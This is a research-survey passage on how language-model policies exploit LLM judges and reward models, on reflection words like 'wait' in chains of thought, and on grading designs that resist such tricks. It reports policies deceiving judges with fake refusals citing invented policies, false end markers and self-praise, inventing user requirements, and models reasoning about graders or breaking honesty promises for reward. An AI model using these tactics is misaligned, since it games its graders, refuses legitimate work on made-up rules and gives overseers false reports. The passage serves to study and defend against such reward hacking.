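The reference's scores kept rising for policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the reference too.

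In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. The Llama policy refused, claiming that "platform policy" prohibited writing text. It then added a false sign that its response had ended, a comment that the response had "correctly refused the task", and an invented policy that banned this exact request. The reference gave the answer a 9. It had been instructed to check for content crafted to earn a high score, but concluded in its written reasoning that there was none. The researchers found the same strategy throughout 100 answers they inspected, and several changes to the reference's prompt failed to stop it.

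The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. GPT-4.1 was the judge on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 90% on creative writing, close to the 92% of OpenAI's much stronger o3, but only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares two answers, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts. It invented requirements and added them to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine and mark down the other answer for missing them.

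### What the deceptive answers show about markers

The published refusal works through false claims about the rules, a fake boundary in the text and self-praise. It contains no reasoning markers such as an announced plan, a pause, a hedge or a drawn distinction. The self-praise resembles a self-check, but it imitates a grader's verdict rather than announcing a check, as "let me verify this" does.

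The case therefore doesn't show whether reasoning judges give credit for markers. A marker can't raise the score of an answer that already earns the maximum, so even a judge that favours markers wouldn't reward the policy for adding them. A smaller bias could have affected the policies earlier, while their scores were rising slowly. Counting markers at each stage of training and inserting them into ordinary answers would test for such a bias.

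The case shows that a judge can reason in writing without checking what it reads. The reference's reasoning mostly repeated the policy's claims that the request was prohibited and the refusal was clear. A judge could accept an empty self-check in the same way, by writing that the result had been verified.

Lyu and colleagues tested a 1.5B-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and a version of it fine-tuned to verify mathematical answers. The original accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 37% of problems, and the fine-tuned version did so on 61%. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't guarantee that it will reject a response containing only an opening phrase.

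### Why a fixed test can mislead

In the study by Liu and colleagues, agreement with the reference on a fixed set of answers did not predict what happened in training. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement on the fixed test | Reference's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 4B | 0.86 | High |
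| Reasoning, 8B | 0.89 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the reference's reasoning | 0.86 | Low |
| Direct, 14B | 0.88 | Low |
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics written by the reference | 0.90 | Low |

The direct judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policies trained against it still ended with low scores from the reference. The policies that ended with high scores got them by deception rather than by giving good answers. Judges trained to imitate the reference's reasoning may also have acquired its weaknesses, so whatever deceived them deceived the reference too. The third row fits this explanation, because policies trained against a reasoning judge without that imitation deceived only the judge.

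A fixed test measures how often a judge is wrong about one set of answers, but in training the policy changes the answers being judged. Suppose one judge accepts a random 5% of bad answers, and another accepts only the 2% that contain a certain phrase. The second judge does better on the test. But a policy can learn to put the phrase in every answer, and the second judge will then accept all of the policy's bad answers. The policy can learn little from the first judge's errors because they are random.

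Huang, Zeng and colleagues had already seen a policy exploit the more accurate of the two judges derived from DeepSeek-R1, and Lyu and colleagues reproduced the result. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. But on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally harmful, although some errors do no damage in training or even help. Measures that weighted errors by their harm usually predicted a policy's performance better, but the relationship could still be weak.

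A judge can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose in both training runs, but the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained against RRM-32B got worse.

The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' stated reasons with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, the reasons did not match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In an illustrative case, a judge correctly prefers a comforting reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. The judge would pass a test that checks only the verdict, but a policy in training could learn to write bullet points instead of comforting the user. A judge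 that preferred the argued answer about 1914 only because of its opening phrase would have the same fault.

Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tried, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). When a verdict counted only if its reasons also matched, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. The set of judges was small, and their accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73% to 76%, so there was little variation in accuracy to correlate with policy quality. Two judges can also have different but equally valid reasons for the same verdict.

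A judge's accuracy still matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, and that scores predict performance better when a reward model only has to choose the best of several finished answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school arithmetic against judges that had no reference answers and gave direct verdicts. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were generally fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69).

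Even so, two judges with nearly equal initial ability ended up accepting 89% and 76% of one policy's wrong answers. The answers that fooled them were typically fluent solutions with a mistake, and they worked without any special phrase. One, for example, set up every step correctly but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

### What a model may know about graders before training

A policy might not need trial and error to learn what a grader likes. In psychology, demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess an experiment's purpose and adjust their behaviour. A similar argument about language models has four steps.

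1. A model's original training text includes descriptions of reward models, rubrics and tests of AI systems.
2. During reinforcement learning, the model may recognise that something is grading it and use this knowledge to work out what the grader wants.
3. Because graders are imperfect, working this out can earn more reward than simply doing the task.
4. Training then reinforces the habit, even if the model had no prior goal of obtaining reward.

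For reasoning markers, this would mean that a model already associates careful-sounding phrases with high grades and writes them before any grader has rewarded it for doing so. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, this prior knowledge would increase the policy's exposure to the bias, because the policy would produce the rewarded phrases more often from the start.

The evidence is strongest for the later steps. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies "metagaming", meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the task itself. OpenAI reports that this reasoning increased during capabilities training of o3 and newer models, in games as well as in tests of ability and alignment. A talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports an increase in a related behaviour. The share of responses that mentioned a possible evaluation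 rose from 2% in an early version of one model to 20.6% in a late version.

Such remarks might not affect what a model does. A sceptical reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. It also quotes a statement that successful reward hacking remained very rare during the same part of training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for an effect on behaviour by fine-tuning two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented articles, memos and other documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

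A late version of o3 with capabilities training but no safety training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Learning about a grader from documents can therefore change a model's behaviour, and the effect grew during training.

The first step and the extension to markers remain speculative. The researchers planted the beliefs themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training text supplies similar ones. They measured honesty and, in other tests, coding style, but not the use of careful-sounding phrases. A simpler explanation for markers is that models may write "let me verify this" because people write it. Reinforcement learning can then make the phrase more common even if the model has no beliefs about graders.

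The same method could directly test whether beliefs about graders are enough to produce markers. Researchers could give one copy of a model documents claiming that graders reward phrases like "let me verify this", and another copy documents claiming that graders penalise them. The beliefs would be enough if the first copy then used more of these phrases on ordinary questions, before any reinforcement learning on a grader's scores.

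## Reflection words inside a model's chain of thought

A grader could reasonably give some credit for "wait" or "let me check" if models that write these words usually go on to check something. Suppose a model calculates that 17 × 24 is 408 and then writes, "Wait, let me check. 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408." Someone who calls this passage empty could be making any of three claims, and each needs a different test.

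| Claim | In the example | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| The word is unnecessary | The model could make the same check without writing "Wait, let me check" | Block the word and compare accuracy |
| The step is unnecessary | The model would still answer 408 without the whole check | Cut the step or alter its numbers, and see whether the answer changes |
| The written reasoning misreports the processing | The text suggests doubt, but the model had already settled on 408 | Predict the answer from the model's activations, and compare it with what the text has revealed |

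The claims are independent. A useful check needs no announcement, and a real check that finds no mistake leaves the answer as it was.

### Blocking the words

In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) suppressed about 30 words in two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7B counterpart. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "oops", as well as ordinary words such as "I", "we", "let" and "using", but it omits "check" and "verify".

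They suppressed the words in two ways. One was a prompt that asked for formal, objective language and told the model to avoid the listed words. The other set the words' probability to zero during generation. The table gives the accuracy of a single response, averaged over five runs.

| Model and setting | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
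| 1.5B, no suppression | 28.0% | 7.7% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
| 1.5B, prompt | 33.1% | 9.4% | 6.7% | 78.2% |
| 1.5B, words blocked | 28.5% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 75.6% |
| 7B, no suppression | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| 7B, prompt | 61.6% | 32.7% | 23.3% | 87.7% |
| 7B, words blocked | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |

Blocking the words improved the 7B model's accuracy on three of the four sets and lowered it by 1.7 points on GSM8K. The smaller model lost accuracy on both mathematics sets. When the 7B model had 16 attempts at each AIME problem, it solved 58.8% of the problems at least once with the words blocked and 48.1% when they were allowed. It could therefore reach correct solutions without the words, although AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

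The researchers also blocked two control lists, one of random words and one of words about as frequent as the reflection words. The 7B model did worse on all four sets with either control list blocked than with the reflection words blocked. The prompt results are harder to interpret. The prompt raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard by 5.1 points, but a prompt listing random words raised it by 4.4, so most of the gain came from something other than the listed words, perhaps the request for formal language. On MMLU-Pro, the prompt sometimes even made "wait" more frequent.

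To find out whether the models still checked their work, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini label each response as containing reflection during the reasoning, after the answer, both or neither. With the words blocked, almost all of the 7B model's reflective responses on GSM8K stayed reflective. In one of them, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350. Under the prompt, many responses no longer contained reflection, and accuracy was also lower. This is consistent with the checks being useful, but the prompt also changed the style of the whole response.

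These findings depend on an LLM judge, and the researchers report no comparison with human labels. They told the judge to look for actual recalculation or reconsideration, but most of their examples of reflection contain "wait". The judge may have missed checks that lacked the word. It may also have counted an announcement such as "rereading the problem" as a check even if no actual check followed.

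### Larger models and conflicting results

In an earlier paper, *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked a shorter list of words, including "wait", "but", "check" and "verify", in larger models. The table gives accuracy on three sets of competition problems before and after blocking.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in length |
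|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −16% to −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% to −28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −13% to −16% |

Accuracy hardly changed without the reflection words on AIME, where two points amount to three answers out of 150. Prompting the models to skip their reasoning lowered accuracy far more, to 47% for QwQ-32B and 25% for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024.

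In at least one published example, Qwen3-32B also kept checking its work when reflection words were blocked. It discarded an invalid root and tested its solution in both original equations. Without the block, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times.

Two other papers report similar results. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that penalising reflection words saved about 1,000 tokens per response on MATH-500 with little loss of accuracy. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a narrower method that blocks "wait" only where the model gives it a low probability. Performance stayed about the same, and the model used other words to introduce the checks it still needed.

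But some models do worse without these words. Wang, Feng and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which had learned to reason by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). These models lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025 when the words were blocked. The 7B model in the study by Yu and colleagues was also distilled, yet it gained slightly on AIME 2024. A length limit may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, whereas the larger models in the earlier study averaged about 13,000 to 16,000 tokens on AIME. Blocking the words could help under the tighter limit simply because the model finishes in time.

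Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, present the strongest evidence that these words help a model reason. They estimated how much information a model's internal state contains about the correct answer as it generates each token. In six reasoning models, this measure peaked sharply at 0.5% to 5% of tokens, often where the model was about to write "so", "hmm", "wait" or "therefore". Suppressing the words found at these peaks clearly harmed performance in mathematics, while suppressing the same number of other words had little effect.

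Five of the six models were distilled, so this result fits the losses that Wang, Feng and colleagues found. The list also contains words like "so" and "therefore", which introduce conclusions, so blocking the listed words removes more than hesitation. A peak shows that the internal state at that point is informative about the answer, but it doesn't show that the model then checks anything.

### Removing or altering the steps

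*First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight models and found that more than 90% of their written reflections confirmed an answer the model had already given. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easier problems.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested whether later steps in a chain of thought have any effect. They cut the chain after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They used three models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) and kept only cases in which the reasoning had clearly helped.

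The models' confidence in their final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models often hedged and rechecked afterwards, but this barely changed the answer. Before the jump, they were sometimes highly confident in a different answer and then dropped it, so some of their reconsideration was real.

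The researchers also altered numbers on either side of the jump in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered before the jump | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later steps matter less, but they still affect the answers. Altering half of their numbers changed 28% of the answers. The comparison can't show whether a late check would catch an early mistake, because when the researchers altered the early numbers, they removed everything after the jump, including any checks.

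The study of decorative steps by Zhao, Sun and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They scored each step by averaging two effects on the model's confidence in its original answer:

score = ½ × (|effect of altering the step, earlier steps intact| + |effect of altering the step, earlier steps altered|)

The first effect shows whether the model's answer depends on the step when everything before it is sound. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to its original answer when the earlier numbers are wrong, as a good check should. A step counts as decorative if its score is at most 0.005, or half a percentage point of confidence. Nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on mathematics problems were decorative, as were nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, so a step can be decorative without containing a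 reflection word.

Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains of thought. Its accuracy on mathematics problems stayed at 88%, and its average reasoning fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of one third. (The paper reports a reduction of 66%, which is about the share that remained.)

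When a model's self-check was correct but its final answer was wrong, changing the model's activations on the self-check tokens corrected the answer in up to about 51% of cases. The self-check therefore contained usable information.

The two studies seem to disagree about late steps, which scored higher on average in the work by Zhao, Sun and colleagues. A late step often states the answer, so changing its numbers just before asking for the answer can have a large effect even if the step adds nothing new.

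### Changes of approach

A model can also use "wait" when it abandons one method for another. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such shifts in more than a million chains of thought, mostly from small Qwen and Llama models during training. GPT-4o labelled the shifts, and on MATH-500 its labels agreed well with the majority label from human annotators (a kappa of 0.79). The method relied on verbal cues, so it would have missed shifts that lacked such cues.

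Shifts appeared in about 6% of the responses. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly in 14% of responses with a shift and 33% of those without. Comparing responses to the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points. The remaining gap doesn't show that the shifts caused the errors, because a model may be more likely to change its approach when an attempt is already going badly.

The researchers also queried the model a second time with the added text "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as 50,574 answers changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On cryptic crosswords, accuracy rose only 0.45 points. All the cues they compared asked for reconsideration, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the wording from that of a second attempt. Still, accuracy can improve after a request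 to reconsider, even though spontaneous shifts usually accompanied wrong answers.

### What activations reveal before the text does

Boppana and colleagues tested what answer a model had settled on while it was writing, which blocking words and cutting steps can't show. They used the probes described earlier and also interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to make them answer early, with similar results.

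Reconsideration was less common when the model seemed certain. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to recall questions, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% confidence throughout. Reconsiderations made up 1.5% of the steps in these responses and 3.3% in the others. The words therefore carry some information about uncertainty, but the abstract's claim that reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" alongside large internal shifts is too strong.

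On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a change in the probe's prediction as at other times. This didn't hold on harder science questions, and in GPT-OSS the written reconsideration tended to come before the change. So a "wait" is weak evidence that a response involves uncertainty, and even weaker evidence that the model is changing its mind at that moment.

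A probe can also detect a word that the model is about to write, which researchers can mistake for a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe of the same kind, trained to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

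This is a serious problem for some probe studies, but probably less so for the one by Boppana and colleagues, because forcing an early answer gave similar results without a probe. Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B on exam questions, where the final answer was much easier to predict than the next candidate using a probe that read all the reasoning so far.

Even a reliable early prediction wouldn't prove that a later check was fake. In the multiplication example, the model could favour 408 from the start and still catch a mistake if there were one. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that when a model's direct answer was wrong, full reasoning often ended in the same wrong answer. The reasoning may have only justified the first answer, or the model may have made the same mistake twice.

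### Why counting reflection words fails both ways

Suppose the model had instead calculated 17 × 24 as 398. A grader that counts reflection words would credit "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, 398 is right", which checks nothing. It would not credit "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the total should be 408", which corrects the mistake. The suppression experiments show that models do write checks like the second one, without reflection words.

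Using reflection words as a rough guide would also be risky. They are somewhat more common when a model is uncertain, and on mathematics problems, changes of approach were associated with lower accuracy. A grader that rewarded "wait" could therefore favour the attempts most likely to be wrong. Training on that reward would also weaken the link between these words and uncertainty.

Training doesn't need to discourage reflection words. If they help a policy find its mistakes, an outcome reward will make them more common anyway. A grader that reads the reasoning should look for what the model checked and whether that check could have had a different result. Such a grader can still be wrong, because a model can write a correct check and then ignore it. One policy also learned to earn a PRM's reward with elaborate but wrong solutions. A later section covers whether to reward chains of thought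 at all.

A planted mistake would test both the model and the grader. The tester changes 408 to 398 in the model's first calculation and lets the model continue. Zhao, Sun and colleagues altered numbers in this way but then asked for an answer immediately, so the model had no chance to write a new check. The check fails if the model writes "wait, let me check" and confirms 398, and succeeds if the model corrects the number, with or without the word "wait". The tester can then edit the two outputs so that only the failed check contains "wait", and see which one the grader scores higher.

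## Ways to grade reasoning that give less credit to markers

The simplest way to stop a policy from earning reward with empty reasoning is to grade only the final answer. An outcome reward does this, but it gives full credit to a right answer reached through bad steps. Most alternatives still give some credit for good reasoning and are designed to make that credit harder to earn through wording alone.

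### Rewarding the reasoning only when the answer is right

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained policies to write code and gave no credit for the reasoning unless the code worked. An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO. The reward has three parts:

reward = format + outcome + (outcome × reasoning score)

The format term is 1 if the response correctly separates its reasoning from its answer. The outcome term is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. A reward model scores the reasoning as a whole from 0 to 1. The table uses invented scores to compare this rule with a simple sum of the three parts.

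| Response | Format | Outcome | Reasoning score | Simple sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right code, sound reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Wrong code, partly sound reasoning | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Empty answer, fluent talk of careful thought | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The right answer scores highest under both rules, so the gate matters most on problems that the policy can't yet solve. If a group contains only the wrong answer and the empty one, the simple sum gives them GRPO advantages of −1 and +1, and training makes the empty answer more likely. Under the gated rule both score 1.0, so their advantages are zero.

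In the experiments, the simple sum drove the reasoning score close to 1.0 within 50 training steps, while coding performance stopped improving. With the gate, the reasoning score rose slowly and coding performance improved. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did worse than the strict one.

A policy with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks after gated training, compared with 54.9% after training that rewarded only format and outcome, and 50.4% before training. In mathematics, the gate raised the average from 48.0% to 51.5%, though most of that gain comes from two extra problems out of 30 on AIME 2024. The gated coding policy wrote 23% fewer tokens than the one trained on outcomes, so padding probably doesn't explain its reasoning score. Fan and colleagues did not count reasoning markers.

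The method needs tests for every problem and a second model to score the reasoning. To train that model, Fan and colleagues had a larger model write reasoning for coding problems, then make it more or less accurate, rigorous or coherent. On 219 pairs that people had checked, the resulting reward model chose the better reasoning only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate may explain why such a weak grader still helped, since the grader's mistakes could never rank one failed program above another. The policies had at most 7 billion parameters, and training outputs were limited to about 4,000 tokens.

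The gate still lets a marker earn credit among right answers. Suppose two programs both pass, and the reward model gives the first 0.6 and the second 0.7 only because the second includes "let me double-check this". Their advantages are again −1 and +1. Fan and colleagues present the extra signal among right answers as a strength, because an outcome reward alone provides no training signal when every response passes. But on those easy problems, nothing offsets any bias in the reasoning score.

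*BoT-GRPO* (2026) combines an outcome reward with scores for individual steps and gives no credit to any step after the first mistake, so a confident ending can't make up for an early error. The outcome reward is still needed to penalize a response that stops after an opening phrase.

### Retraining on edited answers

Training on truncated solutions teaches a judge to reject one kind of empty response, but training on pairs of edited answers can cover more features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they made two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people then chose between the versions. On average, reward models' preferences differed from the majority's choice in 39.4%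 of pairs.

To retrain the reward models, the researchers took ordinary preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure.

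Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The original reward models favored lists about as much as people did, so there was little to correct. The method also puts the feature in the losing answer of every new pair, which trains the reward model to score it lower whether or not it helps. The pairs also aren't minimal pairs, because GPT-4o edited answers that had already lost.

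The causal-rubric training of Srivastava and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because it never has to name the features that shouldn't matter. Its pairs labelled as ties have their own loss:

tie loss = −½ × [ln P(A preferred) + ln P(B preferred)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the reward model gives each answer a 50% chance, and rises to 1.13 when it gives one answer an 88% chance. The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons designed not to depend on the question.

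| Base model and type of reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | Causal rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, compares two answers | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, scores one answer | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, compares two answers | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores one answer | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

Most of the gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions. On difficult chat questions, the new method did worse than RRM in three of these four comparisons.

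Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters the benchmark's texts in ways that should not change the right verdict. The Gemma model that compares two answers beat the other methods on 21 of 23 alterations. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower, in relative terms, than on the original benchmark, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to wording remained. The method needs a language model to write and check the edits, though a smaller open model, Gemma 3 27B, also worked. The researchers used the reward models to select among finished answers, not to train a policy.

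Neither study edited reasoning markers. A set of pairs for the phrase "the trigger, not the cause" would need pairs in which both answers use the phrase, and the one that supports the claim with an argument beats the one that only asserts it. It would also need pairs graded as ties, in which the answers differ only in an empty "let me verify this". Including only pairs in which the answer with the phrase loses would risk the same overcorrection as with lists.

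### Searching for biases automatically

Retraining on edited pairs usually requires someone to suspect first that a particular feature is earning undue credit. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models look for candidate features.

1. One model reads a set of answers with their reward scores and proposes features that high-scoring answers share.
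2. Another rewrites answers so that each feature is present in one version and absent in the other.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses between them.
4. The search keeps the features that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, proposes variations, and repeats.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward and the judge prefers the version without it. The researchers searched 20 topics for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was the leading model on RewardBench 2 at the time. They ended with 17 candidate biases from seven topics, and a final test on new questions confirmed 10 of them.

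One search began with a proposal about spelling errors, moved on to repeated words and extra spaces, and arrived at triple spaces between words. In the last round of the search, triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41, although the judge preferred them only 3% of the time. In a follow-up test on questions about invented events, specific made-up details raised the reward by 2.52, and the judge preferred them 16% of the time. One of the 17 candidates, a sentence about "what would change my view" in answers about politics, resembles a reasoning marker.

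Calls to the judge are the main expense, which is why the researchers examined only one family of reward models. The first step can only propose features that appear in some of the sampled answers, and it works best when many answers have the feature and many don't. Later variations can find rarer features, such as the triple spaces. A bias the search finds may also never matter in training if the policy would rarely write that way.

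The search has a more serious gap for reasoning markers because it reports a feature only if the judge disfavors it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several reward models all preferred the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction, so a search with such a judge would probably discard it as harmless. Human ratings on a sample of the discarded features would show how much the search misses.

### Rewriting answers before scoring

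A separate model could also restate each answer in plain prose, and the evaluator would score only the restatement. This would remove phrases like "Let me think step by step" before scoring. The design is only a proposal for grading reasoning, but related experiments give some idea of what it could do.

In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in the same style before one of those models judged them. This reduced the judge's bias toward its own answers but did not remove it. A measure of this bias fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and, with a different shared style, from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

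Formatting is an obvious target for such a rewrite. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Rewriting a text's style without changing its content is difficult. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a rewriting prompt to hide whether a person or an AI wrote a peer review, and the prompt forbids "modal hedges". Under that rule, a rewriter could delete a "may", and the evaluator would then grade a bolder claim than the writer made. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) uses a better prompt, which puts consumer complaints in a standard style but requires every claim to stay intact, "including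 its strength and certainty".

A rewriter could also supply reasoning that the answer lacks. A capable model asked to restate the bare answer about 1914 clearly might add a sentence about the alliances. One can test for this by checking that the rewriter keeps the argument in the argued answer and adds none to the bare one. Every graded answer would need an extra model call, which would add a lot of compute to training. Rewriting would also not remove credit that doesn't depend on wording. In the mathematics run with the rewording test, more than half of the gain in reward remained after rewording, although the solutions were still wrong.

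### Checking claims without relying on the judge's impression

A judge can accept an agent's false report even when the evidence contradicts it. One remedy is to give the final decision to checks that persuasive text can't affect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) argues for this, based on months of running systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions to improve its score.

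One system used a model to tune the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The software then filled in a 3 for everything, which happened to be closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt.

In Wahi's later design, a change must pass both mechanical checks and a model's review, and the model can't overrule a failed check. The system then keeps the change only if the measured pass rate does not fall. Wahi also rewrote a judge's rubric over six rounds and found that the gains levelled off. Only a rule about the order of the judge's output helped reliably. This is one practitioner's account, and a model produced the reference labels for 39 of the 54 code collections used in those six rounds.

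A judge can also grade from evidence instead of the writer's text. *BoT-GRPO* trains a policy to write code for web pages. One of its judges receives the user's request and a picture of the finished page, but not the code, so a code comment that claims careful testing can't affect that judge's score. Ordinary software separately checks the code for errors.

Formal proof checking gives the least credit to markers. The software accepts a proof only if every inference follows from stated rules, so writing "let me verify this" doesn't affect the result. Someone still has to translate the original claim into formal language, and the software can't check whether the translation preserves the meaning. Most arguments can't be translated this way. A program can check the date of Austria-Hungary's declaration of war, but not whether the assassination of Franz Ferdinand was merely a trigger for the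 war.

### Splitting the grade into criteria

A rubric replaces one overall impression with separate questions. For the 1914 answer, a grader could ask whether it names a cause other than the assassination, whether it gives evidence for that cause, and whether it explains why war might have come anyway. The bare answer fails all three. "Shows careful reasoning" would be a poor criterion, because an answer could satisfy it with a phrase alone.

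Soumik tested a rubric with five criteria, one of which was "reasoning depth". The rubric alone did not significantly improve agreement with human preferences. Combining it with written analysis and a second run with the answers in swapped positions raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at twice the cost. The judges gave their overall verdict separately from the five scores, so the scores did not have to affect the verdict.

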